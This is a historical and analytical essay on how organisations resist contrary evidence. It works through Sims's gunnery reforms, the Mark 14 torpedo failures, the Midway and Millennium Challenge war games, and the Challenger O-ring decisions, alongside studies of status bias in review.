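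Sims's new post had also existed before he took it. A notice from the time, on the website Maritime History of the Great Lakes, records that Lieutenant Albert Niblack became inspector of target practice in 1901 and drew on the work for his paper "Tactics of the Gun". Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, identifies Niblack as the first holder of the post and a driving force behind the Navy's modernisation, although Sims is the one people remember.

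Sims, a lieutenant, had some support within the service, including from Niblack, Remey and Taylor. Two admirals took him seriously, while the office whose equipment he was criticising did not, which suggests that responsibility for the equipment mattered at least as much as rank. Morison lists Sims's junior rank among the obvious causes, but he too gives more weight to something else, officers' attachment to their devices and to the way of life built around them. These officers did have something to lose, because after 1903 the gunnery officer became one of the most powerful people aboard, and the promotion lists soon reflected it.

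The bureau's conduct still meets all four conditions for hardening. Its claim was testable, Sims had evidence against it, and the chief had received that evidence. The chief then gave 13 reports with scores from working ships less weight than a trial that was not held at sea.

### When rank is a fair guide

Rank can be a fair guide to how far to trust a report that nobody has checked yet. Senior people have usually had more time to learn which results are flukes. An office that receives hundreds of proposals cannot test them all and needs some way to choose. Famous cases also make juniors look more reliable than they are, because historians seldom write about the lieutenants who sent Washington ideas that did not work.

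Rank is still a crude guide when better information is available. An officer who has spent months firing guns at sea may know more about them than an admiral ashore, and his past reports show his reliability better than his rank does. The Navy had only 1,683 commissioned officers in 1900, by Hone's count, and they knew one another, so the bureau could easily have asked whether Sims's earlier work had been sound.

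Rank matters very little once somebody can check the claim directly, but it can matter before then. Suppose a bureau gives a new method a 5 per cent chance of working. A trusted captain is four times as likely to report success if the method works as if it does not. For an unknown lieutenant, the same report is one and a half times as likely. The captain's report raises the chance to about 17 per cent, and the lieutenant's raises it to about 7 per cent.

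The bureau then tries the method on one gun at sea, where a good score is a hundred times more likely if the method works than if it doesn't. After a good score, the chance that the method works is 95 per cent if the captain made the original report and 89 per cent if the lieutenant did. After another good score on a different ship, both figures are above 99.8 per cent, so it hardly matters who made the report.

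The source should also make little difference to whether the bureau runs the trial. At a 7 per cent chance of success, a reliable trial is worth running if the benefit would be more than about fourteen times the cost. The navy was missing with nearly 99 per cent of its shots. Sims was offering a large gain in accuracy, and a trial required only regearing a gun and training its crew.

A replication that doesn't reproduce the conditions that matter can do more harm than having none. The trial at the Navy Yard was cheap, but it didn't reproduce those conditions. When a replication would take years or result in the loss of a fleet, people still have to judge the source.

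Sims had already seen inspection settle an argument aboard his own ship, the new battleship Kentucky. He told the ship's officers that the openings in the gun turrets were big enough to let in enemy shells, and that a man on deck could spit down into the powder magazine. The officers went pale with rage, by his account, but they could inspect the turrets themselves, and after much discussion they admitted he was right.

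### Experiments with names and ranks

Sims's rank counted against him, but so did his manner, his distance from Washington and the bureau's stake in its own gear. Experimenters can separate such factors by presenting the same work under different names or ranks.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did this with a finance paper that two of them had written together. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute. A journal editor sent out 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison comes from the 313 reviewers who accepted an anonymous invitation and only then saw a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name:

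| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The name also affected how reviewers judged the evidence. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions than those who saw no name, and reviewers who saw Inoua's name were less inclined.

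Some of this may be sensible, because a reviewer cannot check everything in a paper and a laureate's record is some evidence about the rest. But a reviewer can largely judge whether the conclusions follow from the data by reading the paper, so the name should not count for much there. The experiment cannot show which reviewers were right, since nobody knows what the paper deserved. A single paper with such an extreme gap in fame is also a poor basis for estimating the usual size of the effect. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* provides weaker evidence from a wider field, covering 21,535 papers at 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see authors' names.

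The name on the finance paper also affected who agreed to read it. Of the researchers who answered, 39 per cent accepted when the invitation named Smith and 29 per cent when it named Inoua. However, those who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it more mildly, which partly offset his disadvantage.

Sims's position was closer to that of a junior employee. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. A randomly assigned label described each piece's author as either a junior engineer (Level 1) or a very senior one (Principal). Under the junior label, the engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure, by about 0.15 of a standard deviation on average. They also thought its author less competent.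 The penalty did not differ detectably with the reviewer's own grade, so senior people favouring each other probably does not explain it.

This effect is small. The engineers left about the same number of comments on the code under either label, and were about equally willing to recommend its author for a job. The label may have changed their general impression without changing how many faults they found. They had little to go on except the code and the label, and nothing depended on their verdicts. Butler and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they cite an experiment with students in which the author's seniority made no difference to ratings of code quality.

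They also compare their result with records from Google, where senior engineers had about 62 per cent lower odds than junior ones of meeting strong resistance from reviewers. They roughly estimate that bias against identical work could account for about a third of that gap. If so, much of the rest may reflect real differences in the work, and rank is a partly accurate guide that people rely on too much.

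Managers do not always judge an idea by who proposed it. In *Blinded by the person?*, Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues (2023) had 38 innovation managers at a multinational technology company rate employees' ideas with and without the proposer's name, unit and location. The researchers expected bias against women and against people from other units and countries, but found none, and an online experiment gave the same result. The managers did not see the proposers' rank, so the study does not show whether rank would have influenced them.

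Distance in rank may matter more than low rank itself. Schweisfurth, Zaggl and colleagues, in *Hierarchical similarity biases in idea evaluation*, studied a firm that let employees allocate company money to one another's ideas. Another version, *Hierarchical Distance and Idea Evaluation in Enterprise Crowdfunding*, reports that 265 employees judged 77 ideas, which made 20,405 pairings of a judge with a proposer. Employees rated ideas more highly when they came from people near their own level. They may have understood those ideas better, since colleagues at the same level often face the same problems. Either way, a lieutenant with a new method would do well to show it to other lieutenants first. Sims got an answer from the bureau only after he had sent his reports round the fleet.

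### Why leaders hear agreement

Status can also keep evidence from reaching the people who would judge it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the specialities of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading figures had lived. After a death, papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by about 21 per cent, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 9 per cent. The rise was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. Most of the newcomers came from other fields.

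Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The eminent scientists do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals, although the study also found fewer newcomers where the dead scientist's close collaborators had such control. Azoulay and colleagues do not attribute the pattern to closed-mindedness among older scientists, since earlier research had found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept radical new theories. If outsiders stayed away because of the reception they expected, the eminent scientists had no contrary work to reject and may not have known that anyone disagreed.

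In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described a similar pattern, which they called organisational silence. Members who expect their leaders to discount what they report stop reporting it. The leaders then hear little disagreement, take this for agreement, and become more confident in a belief their subordinates doubt. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises related research on how groups produce ideas. People often keep a new idea to themselves because they expect others to judge them for it. Junior employees are especially likely to do this when senior ones are present.

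A leader who does not know that subordinates are holding back can treat their silence as nearly conclusive evidence for a doctrine when it is almost worthless. Suppose an admiral has ten captains. Each has a 50 per cent chance of having seen the doctrine fail if it is flawed, and a 10 per cent chance if it is sound. If captains report every failure they see, silence from all ten is about 357 times more likely if the doctrine is sound than if it is flawed (0.9¹⁰ ÷ 0.5¹⁰). But if each captain who has seen a failure has only a one in ten chance of reporting it, the same silence is only about 1.5 times more likely if the doctrine is sound (0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.95¹⁰).

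Fiske may have been one of the officers who gave up, having decided that nobody would listen. When his commanding officer condemned his telescopic sight as useless in 1892, he turned to designing a range finder instead of fighting for the sight. Morison suggests another explanation, with some reservations, which is that Fiske enjoyed inventing devices but lacked Sims's drive to force them on the service.

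Leaders may have caused their members' silence by how they treated earlier reports, though silence alone does not count as hardening. An officer who read Sims's papers and then heard that officials in Washington were calling Sims a liar had good reason to keep his own doubts to himself.

When Sims took command of the Atlantic destroyer flotilla in 1913, he made it easier for his officers to disagree. According to Hone, Sims asked his captains what they would do if the fleet commander told them where the enemy was and ordered them to attack. They could not agree and did not really know, and Sims told them, "Neither do I." They worked out a scheme with model ships on his cabin floor. He bet them that half of it would prove wrong at sea, so a captain who reported a failure would be confirming his commander's prediction. About half the scheme did prove wrong, and they spent a year correcting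 it before Sims offered to demonstrate it to the fleet's commander-in-chief.

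## Refusing, rerunning or explaining away tests

Sims bet his destroyer captains that half their scheme would fail at sea, and they then tested it there. People who want to keep a doctrine can refuse to run such a test, change or replace its outcome, or blame a failure on something other than the doctrine, such as a careless crew.

An organisation can be right to refuse a test, rerun it or explain away the result, since some tests are not worth the expense and some crews are careless. It is often hard to tell afterwards whether an excuse was sound. The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, the main weapon of its submarines in the Second World War, is an unusually clear case because later trials showed which excuses were true.

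### A torpedo that nobody had properly tested

The Bureau of Ordnance, which had once rebutted Sims, developed its torpedoes at a station in Newport, Rhode Island. It gave the Mark 14 an exploder with two triggers. The magnetic trigger responded to a steel ship's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, so that the torpedo could explode beneath the keel, where a hull is most vulnerable. The contact trigger fired when the torpedo struck the ship's side. The Navy equipped its submarines with the Mark 14, believing that it would keep to its set depth and that both triggers would work.

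Money was the main reason for not testing this belief. F. J. Milford's history of American torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League puts the price of one at about $10,000, as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. The whole Navy had less than $350 million a year on average between 1923 and 1934, and few officers wanted to answer for destroying a torpedo. Crews therefore practised with torpedoes whose heads held water instead of explosive. The water emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* explains that crews also set the torpedo to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it. Such a shot could not test the exploder, and a torpedo that ran too deep looked like a success.

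The magnetic trigger had only two live trials, both in 1926 against an old submarine. One torpedo passed beneath it without exploding and the other sank it, according to *A New Perspective*, another Naval Submarine League article. One success in two shots is weak evidence of the trigger's reliability, because the chance of that result is 42 per cent whether a trigger works 70 per cent of the time or only 30 per cent. For a trigger that works 90 per cent of the time, the chance is only 18 per cent, so the trials should have made the bureau doubt that it had a reliable weapon. Twenty more live shots would have used up about $200,000 worth of torpedoes, less than 0.1 per cent of a year's naval budget.

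### Lockwood's fishing net

By October 1941 engineers at Newport had evidence that the Mark 14 torpedo ran about four feet too deep, but they did not tell the submarine commands. After the United States entered the war, captains began to report torpedoes passing under their targets. The chief of the bureau ordered more tests in February and March 1942, which again showed the torpedo running four feet too deep, and the bureau told the whole submarine force at the end of April. It believed the cause was a calibration mistake. Newport had adjusted the torpedoes with test heads that were lighter than real warheads, and a heavier nose made them run deeper.

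Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in the south-west Pacific, suspected a larger error. He hung a fishing net in a bay at Albany, Australia, and on 20 June 1942 had a submarine fire at it from 850 yards. A torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut a hole at 25 feet. Lockwood ran the test without the bureau's approval, at a risk to his career according to another account from the Naval Submarine League. The bureau rejected his findings on technical grounds. He repeated the trial, found an error of 11 feet, and asked the bureau to run an equivalent test. Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's most senior officer, also intervened. On 1 August the bureau reported that its own tests at Newport showed an error of 10 feet.

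The lighter test heads caused part of the error, and the way the torpedo measured its depth caused the rest. Water pressure rises with depth, so the depth gear measured the pressure outside the torpedo and moved the rudders until that pressure matched the one expected at the set depth. But water flowing past a fast torpedo makes the pressure on its skin uneven. The gear took its reading near the tail, where the pressure was too low, and so steered the torpedo below the set depth.

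These differences grow with the square of the speed. According to Milford, the full pressure of the oncoming water at the nose is equal to 39 feet of depth at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. If the heavier warhead accounted for four of the 11 feet, a sensor reading too low by only about 8 per cent of that 88 feet would account for the other seven.

Newport missed the error because it checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure. The recorder sat in the test head, where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount, so it showed the intended depth when the torpedo was running too deep. Engineers could test the recorder in still water and find it accurate, because the error appeared only when water was moving past it. Firing through a net avoids this error because the hole is at the depth where the torpedo went through.

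### The faults in the exploder

Correcting the depth did not make the torpedo reliable. The magnetic trigger often failed, or exploded the torpedo before it reached the target. The trigger responded to changes in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field. Beneath a ship, these changes are sharpest in places where the field points steeply downward. The field dips at about 60 degrees at Newport but is horizontal at the magnetic equator, and the submarines were fighting much nearer the equator.

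Captains had doubted the exploder since the first weeks of the war. On Christmas Eve 1941 Lieutenant Commander Tyrell Jacobs of the submarine Sargo fired eight torpedoes at a Japanese transport and none exploded, according to HistoryNet. On that patrol he had his crew disconnect the magnetic trigger and got into trouble for it. The bureau first denied there was a problem and later issued complicated instructions for adjusting the exploder to different latitudes.

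In April 1943 the bureau conceded that the exploder was liable to go off early at shallow settings. In May it proposed increasing the distance a torpedo travelled before the exploder armed itself from 450 yards to 700, and predicted that this and further restrictions would make the exploder 10 to 30 per cent more effective. King found the longer distance unacceptable. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic trigger. The next day the bureau asked him why. He answered that the trigger was ineffective, and that captains had no practical way to choose the conditions it needed.

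With the magnetic trigger disconnected, torpedoes began to hit ships without exploding. That summer Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit of the submarine Tinosa fired eight torpedoes at a large, stationary tanker from 850 yards, at the recommended angle of 90 degrees. He returned with what the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* calls convincing data that the contact trigger was defective.

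Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had two live torpedoes fired at a cliff in Hawaii. One failed to explode, and his men recovered it, at some risk, and took it apart. The firing pin had moved but had not struck hard enough. They then dropped ten dummy warheads with real exploders from 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven of the exploders failed. An object falling that far lands at about 45 knots, so the impact was close to a direct hit at the torpedo's full speed of 46 knots.

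Newport had taken the contact mechanism from older exploders, and it had worked in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 was faster. The force of a direct hit grows with the square of the speed, so it was nearly twice as great in the Mark 14 and bent the pins that guided the mechanism. Glancing hits were gentler and often set off the exploder, so captains who followed the textbook and hit their targets squarely were more likely to get duds. Lighter parts solved the problem, and on 30 September 1943 the submarine Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes.

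Each fault had made the next one harder to see. A torpedo that passed under a ship or exploded early could not test the contact trigger. The magnetic trigger was supposed to work beneath the keel, so people could mistake a torpedo that had run too deep for one whose magnetic trigger had failed. Captains also overestimated their success. In 1942 they fired 1,442 torpedoes and claimed 211 ships, but Japanese records examined after the war reduced this to 109, according to the Defense Media Network.

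### When it is right to blame the test

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict a result, the experimenter must also assume that the instruments work, that the crew followed the procedure and that nothing else interfered. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but logic alone cannot show which. The bureau could therefore reasonably doubt Lockwood's trial.

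Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that the torpedo is no more than four feet out, and 80 per cent sure that submariners with a fishing net can run a sound trial. Assume for simplicity that the net will show a large error only if the torpedo, the trial or both are at fault, and always will in those cases. The chance that both are sound is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and a large error rules this out. The remaining 28 per cent consists of an 18 per cent chance that only the trial is at fault, an 8 per cent chance that only the torpedo is, and a 2 per cent chance that both are. The official should now be 18/28, or 64 per cent, sure of the torpedo, and may still think the trial is more likely to be at fault.

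Someone then repeats the trial in a way that meets the official's objections, so that he is 99 per cent sure the new trial is sound. If the same error appears, his confidence in the torpedo should fall to about 2 per cent. He could reasonably blame the first trial, but that only justified running a better one.

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists may protect a theory by adding assumptions, but that these count as progress only if they predict something new and some of the predictions turn out to be true. An assumption that only explains the failed test does not meet this standard. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position.

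The bureau's explanations for the Mark 14 can be judged in the same way:

| Explanation | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test heads were lighter than warheads | An error of about 4 feet | The nets showed about 11 feet |
| Lockwood's trial was unsound | A sound trial would show about 4 feet | Lockwood's repeat showed 11 feet, and Newport's own test 10 |
| Crews had not set the exploder for their latitude | The right settings would cure the failures | Nimitz judged it impracticable to choose the right conditions |
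| The exploder armed too soon | A longer run, with other limits, would add 10 to 30 per cent to its effectiveness | King rejected the longer run |

The first of these explanations was reasonable, because it gave a definite figure that anyone could check and was partly true. But the bureau was wrong to keep treating it as the whole explanation after the net had shown an error almost three times as large. The bureau also examined the net more critically than its own recorder. Both depended on assumptions, but Newport had never checked the recorder against a direct measurement of depth while a torpedo was running, so the recorder's readings were almost no evidence that the torpedo was sound.

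The latitude explanation was physically sound, and the British and German navies had similar trouble with their own magnetic exploders. But it was a poor defence of this exploder because it implied that it would work worst in the waters where the Navy needed it. Each new restriction also narrowed the bureau's claim, and by May 1943 it was defending an exploder that might work under conditions a captain could seldom arrange during an attack.

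*A New Perspective* reports that the Navy held captains responsible for duds and apparent misses, and that this stayed on their records. Daspit's attack was strong evidence that poor shooting was not the cause, because an experienced crew firing at a stationary ship from 850 yards should have had little trouble.

The bureau held firm on depth only briefly. It conceded six weeks after the first net trial, which would be quick in peacetime but was slow when submarines were going into action with a torpedo that ran under its targets. The magnetic trigger is a worse case, because reports of failure reached the bureau for well over a year. A few dozen live test shots in tropical waters would have used few torpedoes compared with the number crews were already wasting. The bureau did have some evidence on its side, since Milford thinks the magnetic trigger sank some ships and perhaps many, but that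 was a reason to measure how often it worked.

Milford also warns against accepting all of the submariners' account, because they tended to exaggerate their own part in the repairs and play down Newport's. *A New Perspective* defends the bureau more strongly, citing the much better exploders it had in service by the end of the war. Those exploders show that its engineers could learn, but they have little bearing on how the bureau treated the reports it received in 1942.

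### Whether Lockwood's position mattered

Lockwood and the chief of the bureau were both admirals, so low rank cannot explain why the bureau resisted him, but he came from outside the office responsible for the torpedo. The bureau accepted an error of 4 feet when Newport found it, rejected 11 feet when Lockwood found it, and accepted 10 feet once Newport had found that too. The bureau may have done this because it trusted its own methods more, but those methods were worse than Lockwood's and it had not checked them.

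Newport was unusually closed to outsiders. After 1923 it had a monopoly on developing and making torpedoes, and it guarded the magnetic exploder so closely that some of the officers who would use it did not fully know how it worked. Milford thinks this left nobody to ask hard questions about the design. At about the same time, the same bureau brought in several private companies to help develop its gunnery instruments, which was also a secret project, so secrecy and pride in its own work did not have to lead to isolation.

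Admiral Ralph Christie is a useful comparison because he was no longer in the office responsible for the magnetic exploder, which *A New Perspective* says he invented. He commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific after Lockwood, outside Nimitz's command, and kept the exploder in use after Nimitz had given it up. In September 1943 one of his captains, H. P. Hottle, told him that it was better to sink ships than to go on proving that "a really useless mechanism" could sometimes work. Christie eventually gave way and wrote in his diary, "We are licked." Milford dates his decision to December 1943, and the other account dates it to March 1944.

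If loyalty to the bureau had mattered most, Christie should have been as ready as Lockwood to drop the trigger. His conduct suggests that having created the device mattered more, as Morison thought it had for the officers who resisted Sims. One admiral is not much evidence, but the German navy provides a little more. Its torpedo establishment had nearly the same faults in its weapons and responded in many of the same ways, and four senior officers were tried by court martial for it.

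### The games before Midway

The bureau explained away the results of net tests but never altered them. In a war game, the person in charge can change the result. The best-known example is the Japanese navy's game aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before the navy lost four aircraft carriers at Midway.

In the usual story of the Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway, the officer playing the Americans sank Japanese carriers, and the umpires put them back. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* adds that this officer had done exactly what the American commander later did, and that the umpire ruled it impossible. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by its curator Rob Doane, gives a more detailed and rather different account. The American player sent land-based bombers from Midway against the carriers. An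 umpire rolled dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, overruled the umpire and allowed only three hits, which saved the Akagi. The Kaga was still counted as sunk, but it reappeared in a game about the next operation.

This account depends on one witness, Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded the Akagi's air group and co-wrote a 1951 book on the battle. He wrote for Japanese readers who had turned against their wartime leaders, and he got important things wrong. He claimed that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a great attack when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that the Japanese aircraft were still in their hangars. HistoryNet's *Midway Inquest* credits Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's *Shattered Sword* (2005) with demolishing his credibility.

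Parshall and Tully nevertheless call the games "four days of scripted silliness". Like Fuchida, they believe the staff treated them as a formality. A reader can accept this judgement and still doubt the story about the dice, because staff officers who meant to approve a plan could have held a useless game without anyone reversing a result.

Even if the story is true, Ugaki may have been right that nine hits was too many. In the real battle, American B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude without hitting a ship, so three hits was closer to the truth. The dice were not evidence of the bombers' accuracy, because whoever wrote the rules had set the odds of a hit. Ugaki was blaming an auxiliary assumption about bombing accuracy that was in fact wrong.

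Even without the dice result, the game could have taught the staff that American aircraft might find the carriers first. A planner who thought nine hits was absurd could have kept the attack and asked what would happen if dive bombers made it. Dive bombers could hit a moving ship, and they sank the carriers in June. Doane does not regard the reversal as proof of overconfidence, and on the surviving evidence it does not meet the conditions for hardening. Nobody can establish what Ugaki knew, and the result he is supposed to have thrown out was poor evidence.

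### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the American armed forces held a war game that left much better records. Congress had ordered the military to explore how it would fight after 2010, and US Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas for all the services, spent two years and $250 million on the resulting exercise, Millennium Challenge. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, involved 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with live troops. It was meant to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and close coordination would let a smaller force win quickly. A Pentagon news story by Garamone (2002), *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, opened with the remark that combat is the wrong place to find out that a theory of warfare does not work.

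Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a Gulf power, in the Millennium Challenge war game, which was set in 2007. He had also played the enemy in the previous year's game, where the controllers treated an assumption as a result when they told him that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander did not know where they were. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its ideas. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior people involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that when Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next game would be honest.

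Van Riper expected the Americans to attack first, so he attacked before they could. He fired missiles from land, aircraft and merchant ships while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Within five or ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had real paratroops and marines waiting who could land only within a 36-hour window, so he told the controllers to refloat the fleet.

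Van Riper wrote a report for his superiors that August. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, after a request that The Spokesman-Review dates to 2013. In the report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he says that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage from the simulation. The controllers reduced the number of ships destroyed to four, none of them a major warship. Van Riper says that they based their figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [the American side] to continue the exercise".

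Somebody also found a flaw that had prevented one type of American missile in the simulation from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which saved one ship, the cruiser Antietam. In this case an auxiliary assumption really was false, and the people who suspected it worked out how much difference it made, whereas the controllers' figure was not based on any such calculation.

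From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers made the enemy force switch on its radars so that the Americans could find and destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops. When the Americans could not gather enough strength to take four islands, the controllers arranged for the defenders of two of them to surrender. Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser. The Americans then achieved most of their aims.

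The organisers replied that he had misunderstood the event. Nextgov (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguished an experiment, which people can adjust to see what happens, from an exercise, in which two sides play freely. Kernan made a similar argument at a September briefing, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the enemy could think for itself but had to be constrained because the troops and the time were limited. This argument has some merit, because if the game had stopped on the day the fleet sank, thousands of people would have lost their training and nobody would have learned whether the new command systems worked.

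But Kernan had said beforehand that the game was free play and that the enemy could win, and he later said he wished he had not used those words. Restarting a game does no harm to the evidence as long as people record the first result and count it. The bigger difficulty is that the controllers had decided that the Americans would win, so the victory was no evidence for the new ideas. Joint Forces Command admitted in its final report that the controllers had scripted the outcome, so Van Riper's complaint does not depend only on the word of a well-known sceptic of the ideas he was helping to test.

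Defenders of the new ideas had another explanation available. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) suggested that the result might reflect Van Riper's skill as a tactician more than any deeper failure. It also noted that the narrow waters suited a surprise attack, and that hitting every major ship at once would have needed close coordination. By Lakatos's standard these are promising explanations, because they predict that the fleet would survive against an ordinary commander or in open water. A few more runs of the opening attack, on computers and without live troops, could have tested both predictions.

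Whether the doctrine had hardened depends on how the leaders responded to the result, and their responses differed. Zenko reports that officials stressed to the press that the event had validated all 11 of its major concepts, a claim that the later, scripted part of the game could not support. In September, however, Kernan sent forward only two of the four main ideas and held back the other two, which were central to the theory of quick victory. In his opening statement he attributed this to missing tools and methods, not to the loss of the fleet. Van Riper gave copies of his report to six senior leaders and heard nothing back. General B. B. Bell, who had commanded the losing fleet, took the defeat more seriously than the organisers had. He called it "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson", and estimates that in his later commands he set up at least 20 teams to play the enemy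 against his own plans.

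## Taking past success as proof

Success is harder to learn from than a defeat like Bell's, because a flawed method can work many times before it fails. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 24 times before it lost Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. Seals of the type that failed that day had been showing damage since the second flight.

### Damage that became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Two rubber O-rings sealed each field joint, where one segment met the next. When the motor lit, pressure pushed the first ring into the gap between the steel parts to seal it. The second ring was a backup. A layer of putty kept the burning gas away from both. Similar seals closed the joint at the nozzle.

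The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when it did, NASA and Thiokol responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable:

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
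| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it |
| January 1985 | Soot beyond the first ring, and the first sign of heat on a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |

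The limit of 0.090 inches seemed safe because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5 per cent, and the calculation applied only to a ring that had already sealed. If a ring failed to seal, gas kept flowing past it and could remove much more rubber, as happened in April 1985.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, attributed the April failure to the way technicians had checked the joint before launch. They forced air between the rings, and at the pressure they had used on that nozzle, the putty could hide a ring that couldn't seal. They would use a higher pressure in future. The explanation was reasonable, and test data supported it. But the higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, and each hole let a jet of hot gas reach the ring. As the nozzle check pressure rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per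 square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. On two of the six flights between Mulloy's constraint and Challenger's last launch, gas got past the first nozzle ring again, despite the higher pressure.

Some engineers doubted the joint before the Shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a booster case with water under pressure, and the joint opened slightly when the design required it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos of protest for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either. In 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the seal as one whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Several of them still believed the second ring would provide a working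 backup in all but the worst cases.

### Boisjoly's memo and the night before the launch

On 31 July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that it had been a mistake to accept that they could "fly without fear of failure" while they looked for a solution. The nozzle damage from April had changed his mind. He warned that if a first ring failed in the same way in a field joint, the second might be unable to follow the metal as it moved apart. He thought the joint might or might not hold, and that people would die if it did not.

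Thiokol had also tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In a real joint, the second ring had only a slight chance of sealing after about a third of a second.

In August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the full history of erosion. They described the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to continue flying. Thiokol set up a task force, but by October its members were complaining of delays, and one manager, Robert Ebeling, opened his report with "HELP!" He told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but later testified that he had not told "the right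 people". In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who wrote the first request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to". On 23 January 1986, somebody at Marshall marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

Forecasters expected unusually cold weather for Challenger's launch. Thiokol and NASA held a three-hour teleconference on the evening of 27 January, according to teaching material from the University of Waterloo. Thiokol first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Its management then reversed the recommendation, although its engineers remained opposed. The joint was at 31°F when Challenger took off. The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation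 or the engineers' continuing opposition.

### What 24 flights could show

If each flight has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, the probability of 24 flights without a disaster is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.117. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the Shuttle's record was therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent, or one flight in eight or nine. To rule out a rate worse than 1 in 100,000 by the same method, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a disaster.

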